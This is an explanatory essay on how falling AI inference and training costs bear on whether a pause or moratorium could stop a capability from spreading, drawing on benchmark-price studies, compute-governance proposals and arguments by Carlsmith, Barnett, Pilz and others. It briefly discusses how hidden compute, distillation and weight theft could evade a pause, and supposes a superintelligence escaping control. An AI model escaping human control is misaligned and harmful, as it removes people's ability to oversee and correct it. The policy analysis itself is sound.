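# Falling AI inference costs and whether a moratorium could stop a capability from spreading

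## What inference costs are and what a moratorium would stop

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to get answers or work from it, and the cost of inference at any given quality of result has fallen fast in recent years. Some people therefore doubt that a worldwide moratorium on developing stronger AI could keep a capability in few hands for long. They argue that it would hold back the next model, but the present one would keep getting cheaper until many more people could use or rebuild it. Whether they are right depends on which costs fall and which activities the moratorium stops.

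On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in the US Congress to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Eleven days earlier, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace for their own models (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

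### Tokens, prices and the cost of a task

Training is the long calculation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to input. Inference is running the trained model, which happens each time somebody uses it. Both take compute, the amount of calculation done on specialised chips. A developer pays for training before the model has any customers, while inference adds a cost with every use.

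Language models process text in tokens, chunks about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the million tokens, at one rate for input (the text that goes in) and a higher rate for output (the text that comes out, including the intermediate steps that a "reasoning" model writes before its answer). Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The Chinese company DeepSeek listed its V4 Pro model in September at peak rates of $1.32 and $3.96, which *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) uses to work out the cost of its experiments. The formula is the same for any model:

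cost of a task = (input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens) ÷ 1,000,000

A task with 20,000 tokens of input, roughly a long report, and 5,000 tokens of output costs 36 cents on Fable 5.2, with 16 cents for the input and 20 cents for the output. The same number of tokens costs a little under 5 cents on V4 Pro.

That comparison assumes that both models need the same number of tokens, and they may not. Suppose the cheaper model tried several approaches that failed and wrote 100,000 tokens before it finished. The task would then cost 42 cents, more than on the model whose output tokens are ten times the price. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore prices whole benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price of those tokens. The paper points out that recent reasoning models can have a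 lower price per token and still cost more in total.

Failures cost money too. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of companies' inference services, therefore divides the cost of an attempt by the share of attempts that succeed. If the 36-cent model in the example is right nine times in ten, each correct answer costs 40 cents. If the 42-cent model is right six times in ten, each correct answer costs 70 cents. A model that always fails has an infinite cost per correct answer, however cheap its tokens. (The sum leaves out the cost of telling right answers from wrong ones, which on a multiple-choice test is nothing and in ordinary work may be a good deal.)

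### A fixed capability and the newest model

Arguments about a pause depend on the fixed-capability cost, which is the lowest cost, at a given date, of reaching a set level of performance. The level might be a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. The model that reaches the level at the lowest cost usually changes from month to month.

This is different from the cost of using the newest and best model, and the two can move in opposite directions. In the invented figures below, the price of a unit of inference falls by a factor of ten every year, while each year's best model uses thirty times as many units per question as the previous year's.

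| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score any model reaches | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| Cost per question on the best model | $1.00 | $3.00 | $9.00 |
| Lowest cost per question of scoring 60% | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.01 |

In this example, the price of the best model triples each year, while the price of the 60% model falls by nine tenths. Real prices have followed a similar pattern. Gundlach and colleagues found that a fixed level of performance got several times cheaper each year while the record-holding models became more expensive to run. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier argued from the same pattern that testing the newest models thoroughly is expensive, perhaps millions of dollars a year, but gives those who pay for it an early look at abilities that will soon be much cheaper to use.

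Suppose a pause begins in Year 2. No stronger model arrives, so 85% remains the best score, and the $9 it costs becomes a fixed-capability cost. The dispute is about what happens to that cost in the following years.

The usual measure of how fast such a cost falls is the annual fall factor, the number of times cheaper something becomes in a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the average fall at about 47% a quarter. Each quarter leaves 53% of the previous quarter's price, so after four quarters 0.53⁴, or about 0.079, of the starting price remains. That is a fall of about 92% a year and, since 1 ÷ 0.079 is about 13, an annual fall factor of "13x a year".

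Small differences in how fast costs fall soon add up. If costs fall 13x a year, the $9 question costs 69 cents after one year, 5 cents after two and less than half a cent after three. If they fall 3x a year, it costs $3, then $1, then 33 cents. After three years, a task that took a million such questions would cost about $4,100 at the faster rate, which a hobbyist could afford, and about $333,000 at the slower rate, which would take a company's budget. Both figures assume a constant rate, which a pause might well change.

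### How a costly capability becomes a cheap one

Much of the fall in inference costs comes from rising algorithmic efficiency, which is the performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Better methods, data and software raise it, so the same chips at the same rental price do more useful work. Costs also fall because chips improve and sellers cut their margins.

In distillation, one such method, a developer trains a smaller, cheaper model on the outputs of a larger one. In a related practice, overtraining, a developer trains a small model for longer than would make sense if training were the only expense. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that such techniques cut inference compute about tenfold but require ten to a hundred times more training compute. Reaching an old level of performance more cheaply therefore often means training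 a new model, which complicates any rule against training.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. Hedlin (2026) explains in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some need specialised machines and others fit on a personal device. Hedlin also reports a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Any company with the chips can offer an open-weight model to customers, so Gundlach and colleagues expect competition to keep its price close to the cost of the hardware it runs on.

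### Three kinds of halt

"Pause" and "moratorium" cover several different rules, which would act on costs in different ways.

A training pause stops the training of more capable models but leaves existing models in use. Companies could still sell access to their existing models, rewrite the software that runs them, and buy better chips to run them on. Unless the rule separately forbade it, they could also distil a model into a smaller one that was no more capable than the original. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) calls for something close to this. It argues that the urgent need is to stop frontier development (work on the most capable models), and that this does not require banning open-weight models or data centres. Its author works at a company that serves open-weight models.

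A research pause covers more than a training pause because it also stops research into more efficient or more capable methods. An engineer who finds a way to run an existing model on half as many chips would comply with a training pause but break a strict research pause. The boundary between research and other work is hard to draw. Distilling a model by a well-known method is arguably not research, and much efficiency work looks like ordinary software maintenance.

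A deployment ban prohibits releasing or running models above a set capability, including existing ones. On its own, it would still let developers train stronger models, as long as they didn't release or run them. But it is the only one of these rules that could take a capability away from people who already have it, at least where it can be enforced.

A legislature can combine them. The sponsors' summary of the US bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes both a temporary pause on advanced AI development and a ban on developing or deploying "superintelligence", roughly AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks. Some calls to slow down fit none of these descriptions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants companies to spend longer on safety work between advances, but writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does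 not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under such a slowdown, every cause of falling costs would presumably keep operating, though more slowly.

### What "a paused capability" can mean

People who say that a paused capability would spread anyway may mean any of three situations, and evidence about falling prices is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

If the capability is already public, anyone can buy or download it, and a lower price directly brings in more users. A company that sells access over the internet can still raise its price, refuse a customer or withdraw the model. As Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a developer loses that control once it publishes the weights. A later moratorium would not bring back the copies people had already downloaded.

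A developer may also have built the capability and withheld it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is a partial example. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) describes it as the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, available only through a verification programme. Its tokens cost the same as Fable's. The verification requirement keeps most people from using it, and a tenfold price cut would not change that. A fully withheld model has no public price. Its abilities would spread only if the developer released it, somebody stole the weights, or another group trained a model as good. The last depends mainly on the cost of training, which inference prices do not measure.

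Finally, the capability may not exist yet, as with superintelligence as the US bill defines it. In that case there is no model to run, so there is no inference price to fall. Better chips or methods could still lower the cost of building the first such system, and a training pause and a research pause would slow that decline to very different degrees.

The line between a capability that is public and one that does not exist yet is less firm than it looks, because cheaper inference can draw better results from an unchanged model. Cottier notes that reasoning models do better on many tasks the more money a user spends on running them. A user with a fixed budget could afford longer reasoning, or many more attempts at the same problem, in the third year of a pause than in the first. However, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* observes that further training can enable a model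 to do tasks that no amount of inference made possible before. A training pause would keep those tasks out of reach of existing models, however cheap they became to run.

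## The argument that falling costs would undo a pause

Keeping some tasks out of reach of existing models would achieve little if somebody could soon build a stronger model cheaply, or if the existing models could already do enough damage. People who expect a pause to fail for these reasons rely on five premises:

1. The cost of a fixed capability falls fast.
2. It would go on falling during a pause.
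3. A lower cost puts the capability in many more hands.
4. Some of those people could do the harm that the pause was there to prevent.
5. Enforcement cannot keep up.

The conclusion depends on all five, and they rest on different evidence. Someone can accept that costs fall thirteenfold a year and still think a pause would hold.

The evidence that costs fall fast comes mainly from price records, but there is also evidence from model sizes. *Small models, big threats* (2026) used benchmark results for more than 5,000 downloadable language models and found that the model size needed for a competitive score shrank more than tenfold in a year. Smaller models run on cheaper machines, so the result also bears on how many people could use them. A good benchmark score does not by itself show that a model can do harm.

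Price records can't show whether prices would keep falling during a pause, because they all come from years when developers were competing to improve their models. The answer depends on which causes of the fall a pause would stop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concluded that only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow one cause of the fall, research into better algorithms. Even those caps would probably need to be combined with other measures, such as legal rules.

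A lower price lets more people use a model only if they can also get whatever else they need, such as the weights, enough chips or a seller's permission. Whether they could then do harm depends on the kind of harm. A cyberattack may take little more than a model and a computer, whereas most physical weapons also require materials and practical skill.

Enforcement is in doubt because many proposals would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, and as algorithms improve, a run below the limit can achieve what once required a run above it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to such rules and identifies two more gaps. Longer reasoning can make a model more dangerous without further training, and distillation can produce a comparable model with much less compute, perhaps little enough to stay under the limit.

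According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the smallest cluster of chips that inspectors must monitor shrinks at the same rate. A threshold of 900 chips would fall to 100 after two years and about 33 after three. Under *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), consumer computers would ideally stay exempt, unless dangerous work came to need very little compute or advanced models had already spread.

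### Why the biggest spenders normally arrive first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models who gains when training gets cheaper. It starts from examples such as an image classifier with 93% accuracy on a standard test, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

The model has two steps. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* operations of compute, at a rate that depends on the price and speed of chips. Those operations then produce a performance *p*, at a rate that depends on the quality of the algorithms. If *f*ₕ stands for the chips and *f*ₐ for the algorithms, then

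*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance requires less investment, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and his co-authors call this the access effect. A given investment also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

The argument involves three kinds of actor: large compute investors, secondary actors such as companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or small groups. All of them want "Capability X", which a model gains once its performance passes some threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training such a model costs $3 billion today and that the cost falls threefold a year. An investor with $1 billion to spend can afford it after one year, a company with $40 million just before the end of the fourth year, and an individual with $100,000 during the tenth.

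The large investor therefore has nearly three years in which no company of the smaller size can match it. By the time the smaller company trains its model for $40 million, the investor's $1 billion buys 25 times as much training as Capability X requires, and the investor has presumably bought something better.

Pilz and colleagues see the period between a capability's discovery and its spread as the time to prepare. Developers can test the new model, tell governments what they find, and use their stronger models defensively, for instance to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. How much this helps depends on the field. In biotechnology, an attacker with a somewhat weaker model may still have the advantage.

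The model assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that nobody can use an AI model that somebody else trained. Dropping the first two assumptions mostly lengthens the lead, because AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, with the fastest growth among the largest investors, and leading developers have become reluctant to publish their methods. If the third assumption fails, the lead can end immediately, since anyone who downloads or steals the weights has the capability without paying for training.

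All of this is about training costs. The access effect also applies directly to inference costs, but the performance effect applies only in part, because longer reasoning cannot always make up for missing training.

Large investors get a capability first in the theoretical model because training takes a large budget, but that order does not carry over to inference. Once an AI model is on general sale, its smallest customer gets the capability on the same day as its largest, and a larger budget only buys more use of it. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. According to Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a more efficient way of running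 models cuts costs immediately, while a better training method has no effect until the next training run.

### What a pause does to the lead

Pilz and his co-authors considered a case in which leaders stop moving ahead because a task has a performance ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further gains hardly matter. A leader at the ceiling gets little from greater efficiency, but the access effect continues, so smaller actors catch up.

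A pause is in effect a legal ceiling on capability. Suppose that, in the example above, it begins as soon as the large investor has trained a model with Capability X. If efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, a company with $40 million can still reach that level nearly three years later, and the investor will no longer have anything better. The investor's remaining advantage is that it can run many more copies. Pilz and colleagues expected a coordinated pause to work only while few actors had the capability. They thought that during a longer pause, the access effect would let more and more actors build dangerous models, and that even global coordination and strict oversight of compute might not fully control the spread.

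The arithmetic leaves out two things that favour a pause. The law also applies to followers, so the leaders lose ground only to those who break it or are outside its jurisdiction. The leaders also do much of the research that makes training cheaper. If they stop, or keep their findings secret, followers have less to copy and the cost may fall more slowly.

In the example, the smaller company reaches Capability X on the same date whether or not the leader pauses. The only difference is that without a pause, the leader would have a much stronger model by then, which might help with defence but might also be the greater danger. Someone who fears that stronger model more than the spread of Capability X can accept this analysis and still want a pause.

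### Compute that escapes the rules

Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, applies similar reasoning to an international agreement. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, and he supports efforts to make restraint possible. He worries that governments can monitor chips much more easily than research. Some chips will escape any agreement, and as algorithms improve, those chips become "increasingly potent as a source of AI capability", at least for people with access to the best algorithms.

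For a sense of scale, Carlsmith takes an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. A rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would then draw level with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The calculation multiplies the number of halvings needed to close the gap (3.3 for a tenth, 6.6 for a hundredth) by the time each takes. Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, which leads to these results:

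| Rogue developer's compute, as a share of the leader's | Halving every 5 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |
| 0.1% | 4.2 years | 6.6 years | 11.6 years |

Better control of chips therefore delays parity considerably. Reducing the compute that escapes control from 10% of the leader's to 1% doubles the time to parity, whatever the rate of progress. A tenth of a leading developer's compute would also be hard to hide, because it means 1,000 to 10,000 GPUs on Barnett's figures for training.

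Carlsmith writes that the seriousness of the problem depends on several factors, including how well governments can control compute, how much of it research, training and inference each require, and how fast algorithms improve during a pause. He expects algorithms to improve more slowly if the pause greatly reduces work on AI capabilities and the compute available for experiments. But AI systems that automate research could speed up that improvement.

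Two more factors depend on the agreement's design: how well approved projects keep their methods secret, and how the agreement handles safety research and the approval of new models. Suppose the United States wants an international body to certify a new model as safe. The body may need to see how the model works, and if its staff include people loyal to China, American officials will expect the methods to leak. Any secret Chinese project could then use them on whatever chips it had. An agreement that stopped everything would avoid this leak, but Carlsmith thinks it would be harder to get governments to adopt and would leave no route to safe development.

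Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing anyone from building and deploying a potentially world-ending system for at least a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer. The coalition could tighten limits on compute as algorithms improve. He considers the difficulty of restricting research a serious and possibly fatal obstacle to a pause of several decades. Matthew Barnett has raised a related objection to indefinite pauses. Carlsmith adds that the first few years would be the most valuable for safety research anyway.

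Peter Barnett is less confident about rules on compute alone. He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and concludes that holding back AI progress for more than a few months would probably require governments to restrict some research as well. At a factor of 60, a developer with 1% of the leader's compute would reach the leader's current capability in about 14 months. Part of the difference is that Barnett is judging whether rules can hold back AI progress rather than whether they can prevent a world-ending system, and AI can progress a long way before anybody is able to build one.

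### The comparison with weapons

Felix Choussat argues in *How powerful AI gets cheap*, a November 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, that cryptography is a better precedent for AI than nuclear weapons, the usual example of a dangerous technology kept in few hands. Enriching nuclear material is expensive, which has helped a handful of states keep most of the production to themselves. Encryption also began as an expensive military technology. In 1943 the US Navy paid $50,000 for each of its codebreaking machines, about $1 million in today's money. Then computers became cheap. Academic researchers published strong encryption methods in the late 1970s, consumers had machines fast enough to use them by the early 1990s, and the US government had lost control of the technology by the end of that decade.

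AI, like encryption, is expensive to design and easy to copy, and the price of computing limits who can use it. Governments' loss of control over encryption was tolerable because encryption mostly protects people. Choussat fears that AI will do more to help attackers, particularly by giving them the expert advice on weapons that they have so far lacked.

The essay estimates when this could happen for a model that can match human scientists. It assumes that training would take 10³⁵ operations, a high estimate, and that a dollar buys about three times as much effective compute each year until progress slows around 2040. On those assumptions, a leading lab could afford the training run by the early 2030s, and the cost would fall to single-digit millions of dollars by the end of that decade. Choussat treats the compute figure as an upper bound, so both dates could come sooner. But the projection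 extends a trend from years of open competition, so it gives little evidence of how fast costs would fall if the leading labs stopped.

Lower training costs would also make theft easier, because more companies would hold dangerous models and many would guard them badly. In one scenario, a start-up raises $110 million in 2035 to train an AI biologist for drug discovery. Hackers steal the weights and sell them, and a buyer eventually posts them online.

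Choussat finds that control is possible during a "nonproliferation window", which opens when a leading lab discovers a dangerous capability and closes when others can afford it. Secrecy and export controls can extend the window, but not indefinitely, because other developers will find the same methods themselves. A permanent solution would need active enforcement against anyone who built such a system, and Choussat suggests that the United States and China might agree to provide it. The essay is therefore an argument for firmer control of AI, not for giving up on control.

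The comparison with encryption is weakest for harms that require more than software, and stronger for cyberattacks. An encryption program is all a person needs to send a secret message, but someone planning a biological weapon with an AI's advice still needs materials and equipment. Pilz and colleagues note that governments can control laboratory equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

### Public, withheld and future capabilities

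The argument's force depends on which kind of capability the pause is meant to hold back.

If people can already download the model, lower costs will almost certainly let more people use it, and enforcement is at its weakest. Barnett thinks it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running a released model that is small enough for an unmonitored cluster. This is a strong objection to a deployment ban that comes after the release, but a weaker one to a training pause, which is meant to prevent the next model. The released model would get cheaper without a pause too, and probably faster.

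If a developer has built the capability but withheld it, the argument depends on security and on the training costs that Pilz and his co-authors model. Followers may not need to steal anything. *Is the cat out of the bag?*, another LessWrong essay, argues that AI techniques are typically simple once discovered, so many groups could soon repeat what a leader has done. If the weights do leak, inference costs determine how many people can use the stolen copy. Even if the model were deleted, a government would have no reliable way to prove to its rivals that no copies remained. Barnett notes that ordinary training already puts copies of the weights on many chips, and that the largest open models take up only about a terabyte.

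For a capability that nobody has built, the argument depends on whether a secret project could get past the frozen frontier. Carlsmith calculates how long it would take to reach that frontier, and a system well beyond it would take longer. Enforcement is also more promising, because inspectors can start with the few very large clusters able to train such a system. Barnett thinks restraining training is "much easier than restraining inference" and would therefore stop people from training dangerous models while letting them keep using safe ones.

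The argument is stronger in one respect for future systems. A fraud tool does serious damage only when many people have it, but a superintelligence that escaped control could be catastrophic even if only one group built it. The pause could therefore fail once costs fell far enough for one determined group outside the agreement to build it.

### Whether the conditions would occur together

Some supporters of a pause reply that this kind of failure requires an unlikely combination of four conditions. Governments would have to wait until AI had caused mass unemployment, and AI systems would have to be close to automating AI research by then. The pause would have to limit compute but not research, and it would have to last long enough for better algorithms to defeat the limits but not long enough for safety research to achieve much. If each condition had an even chance and they were independent,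 all four would hold about 6% of the time. The terms of the pause could lower the odds further, for example by covering research or tightening the limits each year.

This reply is weakest in assuming that the conditions are independent. Governments that wait for visible harm will act when AI is already very capable, which *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* calls a "last-minute wake-up". Systems that can do AI research would then speed up the search for better algorithms, and rules aimed at human researchers would slow it much less. A late pause therefore makes most of the other conditions more likely, so the chance that all of them hold may not be much lower than the chance that the pause comes late. For the same reason, an early pause makes them less likely.

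Carlsmith's rogue developer needs only enough hidden chips and several years of ordinary progress in algorithms, not mass unemployment or automated research. But safety researchers would also have had those years to work.

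## How fast the cost of a fixed benchmark score has fallen

Carlsmith and Barnett based their timetables on estimates of how fast training gets cheaper. There is more evidence about inference, because companies publish their prices and independent testers publish benchmark scores. Even so, estimates of how fast the cost of a fixed score falls range from less than 2x to about 3,200x a year.

Nearly all estimates of how fast the cost has fallen use the threshold method. Researchers still have to choose a test, a score, a period and a unit of cost, and these choices explain much of the disagreement between estimates.

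### The threshold method

A researcher picks a test and a score, lists the models that reach the score, finds the cheapest one at each date, and fits an exponential curve to those lowest prices. The steepness of the curve gives the factor by which the price falls each year.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published price data in March 2025 that include the price of matching GPT-4's score of 33% on the GPQA Diamond test. Each row shows a model that scored at least 33% and was cheaper than every earlier model that did. Prices are per million tokens, with input and output combined into one figure.

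| Model | Date | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | 50% |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

Many other models, such as Claude 3 Opus at $30, passed 33% but don't affect the calculation because a cheaper model had already done so.

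The quickest way to get a rate is to use only the first and last prices:

annual fall factor = (first price ÷ last price)^(1 ÷ years between them)

A fall from $37.50 to $0.12 is about 312-fold. It took 1.75 years, so the annual fall factor is about 26x. But this result depends entirely on two prices, so researchers usually fit a curve to all of them. If *P* is the lowest price after *t* years, a steady exponential fall has the form

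ln *P* = *a* − *bt*

This is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the price falls by a factor of *e*ᵇ each year. For the six prices in the table, *b* is about 3.7, which gives the 40x a year that Epoch AI reported.

The two answers differ because the price fell in steps. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku, the lowest price dropped from $6.00 to $0.50 within about a week. After May 2024, it hardly changed. The fitted line smooths over these steps, so it starts at $53, above the actual first price, and ends at $0.08, below the actual last price.

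Each GPQA Diamond question has four answer options, so guessing would score about 25%, and GPT-4 scored 33%. The 40x annual fall in cost is therefore for doing somewhat better than chance on a hard exam, and it may not apply to scores that would worry a government.

The method also assumes that a price stays available once a model has reached it, so the curve never rises, even if the seller raises the price or withdraws the model. Gundlach and colleagues found some price rises in their own data, generally because cheap hosting companies had stopped serving an old model. They excluded these rises, which makes sense for measuring technical progress, but during a pause, people who relied on the old model would have to pay the higher price.

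### From tenfold a year to 900x

In November 2024 Guido Appenzeller, writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's data support this for the oldest level they cover, GPT-3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The lowest price of a model that matched that score fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to 7 cents in October 2024, slightly more than tenfold a year.

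In March 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI applied the threshold method to six benchmarks, using several scores on most of them. They found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year.

The 9x figure is for matching the score of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, on the MMLU benchmark. Over 19 months, six models set new low prices for that level of performance, and their prices lie fairly close to the fitted line.

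The 900x figure is for matching GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond. Only four models set new price lows for that score, all within seven months. The lowest price fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to $6.00 in June, $2.19 in September and $0.12 in December, a total fall of about 62-fold. The 900x figure extrapolates the fitted pace of decline to a full year.

The last of those prices is for Phi 4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft that scored exactly 53%. If it had scored one point lower, it would not have counted. The next models to set new price lows would have been DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, and the same calculation would have given about 150x a year.

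A slightly lower target score changes the rate even more. For GPT-4 Turbo's score of 50%, the series begins in November 2023 at $15 and ends with the same model at the same 12 cents. Lowering the target by three percentage points on the same test reduces the rate from 900x to about 46x a year, mainly because the series for the lower score covers 13 months instead of seven.

Cottier and colleagues warned that the fastest falls had all come in the latest year of their data and might not last. The fastest rate they found shows that prices can drop very quickly soon after a model first reaches a score, but it is a poor guide to how far prices would fall during a pause of several years.

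### Counting the tokens

Cottier's team measured the price per token, whereas Gundlach and his co-authors measured the cost of a whole test, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Gundlach's team took the cheapest seller's prices for each model from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a website that compares models, and the token counts from Epoch AI's tests.

The data cover April 2024 to November 2025. GPQA Diamond has the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, has only 21 prices for 19 models.

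The main calculation does not fix one score at a time. It uses models with different scores together and estimates how cost depends on both score and date:

ln(cost of the test) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × logit(score) + *β*₂ × years

Here *β*₁ reflects how much more a better score costs, and *β*₂ reflects how the cost of the same score changes from year to year. That cost falls each year by a factor of *e* raised to the power −*β*₂, so a *β*₂ of −1.6 means a fall of about 5x a year.

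The logit of a score *Y* is ln(*Y* ÷ (1 − *Y*)). It gives more weight to differences near the top and bottom of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for nearly twice as much as a rise from 50% to 60%. Gundlach and colleagues chose it because scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute increases, with slow gains near the top.

Their headline results leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a buyer who cared only about score and price would not choose it. The third column of the table gives the 90% confidence interval for each headline rate, which shows how uncertain the rate is.

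| Benchmark | Annual fall factor | 90% interval | With all models included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 3.8x |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 7.0x |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32x | 1.6x |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results as a fall of 5x to 10x a year. A factor below 1 would mean that costs rose, so the software data are too limited to rule out that costs did not fall. Including the models that were poor value lowers all three rates. The researchers think this is because developers design many models for other purposes, such as speed or abilities these tests do not measure.

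They give three reasons for finding a slower fall than Cottier's team did. They counted the extra tokens that newer models use. Their data begin in April 2024 and so exclude the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. And they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, so no single model could affect the result as much as Phi 4 did.

The researchers also grouped models by GPQA score. The cost fell 31x a year in the highest-scoring group and 1.7x a year in the lowest. At those rates, a hundredfold fall takes 16 months in the highest group and nearly nine years in the lowest.

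Rates also vary a lot between tests of the same subject. According to work by Erol and others, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, the expected cost of one correct answer fell 24.5x a year on one mathematics test, MATH 500, but only 3.2x a year on another, AIME 2024.

### Epoch AI's estimate of 13x a year

In September 2026, David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI published a larger study, *The plunging price of thought*. They calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. Since 2023, the cost of a given score has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13x a year, the rate in the earlier examples.

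Less detailed evidence suggests that the cost fell at a similar pace as far back as November 2021, according to Roodman and Bye's summary. They caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market and warn against treating the numbers as exact.

The rate depends on the subject. For games, costs fell 39% to 43% a quarter, or 7x to 10x a year. For mathematics, they fell 50% to 52% a quarter, or 16x to 19x a year. The difference compounds, so after two years at these rates a game score would cost between 1/50 and 1/100 of its original price, while a mathematics score would cost between about 1/250 and 1/360.

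Gundlach's results are lower on average, but the two studies partly agree. Epoch AI's range for mathematics lies inside Gundlach's interval for AIME, and 13x is only slightly above the top of the interval for GPQA Diamond. Both studies count the cost of completing the test, so how they treat tokens probably doesn't explain the rest of the gap. The dates may explain some of it, because Roodman and Emberson's data start earlier and run into 2026.

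Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, repeats the comparison that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing did and 18 times faster than lithium batteries. These ratios compare exponential rates, so a 13x annual fall in AI costs would correspond to about 1.9x a year for DNA sequencing and 1.15x for batteries. But the figures for DNA sequencing and batteries cover two or three decades, and those for AI cover five years at most, so the AI rate is weaker evidence about the next ten years.

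#### The price of 75% on GPQA Diamond

Roodman and Bye illustrate the trend with a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could reach that score at an average cost of about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 a question. A million such questions would have cost about $300,000 at the earlier price and about $400 at the later one.

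Using the unrounded costs, Roodman and Bye calculate a 725-fold fall, or more than 80x a year. That is far above the average of 13x a year for all the scores in the study, which would have cut the cost less than 50-fold over the same period. The example covers only one score, so the same fall should not be expected for every capability.

The date of the final price could also make a large difference. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* announced an 80% cut in Luna's price, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) dated the cut to about three weeks after the launch. If the $0.0004 includes the cut, a question cost about $0.002 at launch, and the cost had fallen 145-fold by then, or roughly 30x a year.

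The economist Alex Tabarrok sees the example as a reason to worry less about open-weight models. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), he argues that the leading developers' models are quickly becoming better, and cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Customers would then have less reason to switch to open models.

If he is right, the cheapest way to reach a score may be a closed model that its owner can withdraw during a pause. Luna is one example. But in November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the best-value models on GPQA Diamond at low and moderate costs were open-weight, which a developer cannot withdraw, while closed models had most of the top scores.

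### Why newly reached scores get cheaper fastest

The cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls fastest just after a model first reaches that score. Roodman and Bye report that the cost drops 66% a quarter at first, equivalent to a 75-fold drop a year. Two years later it drops 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year.

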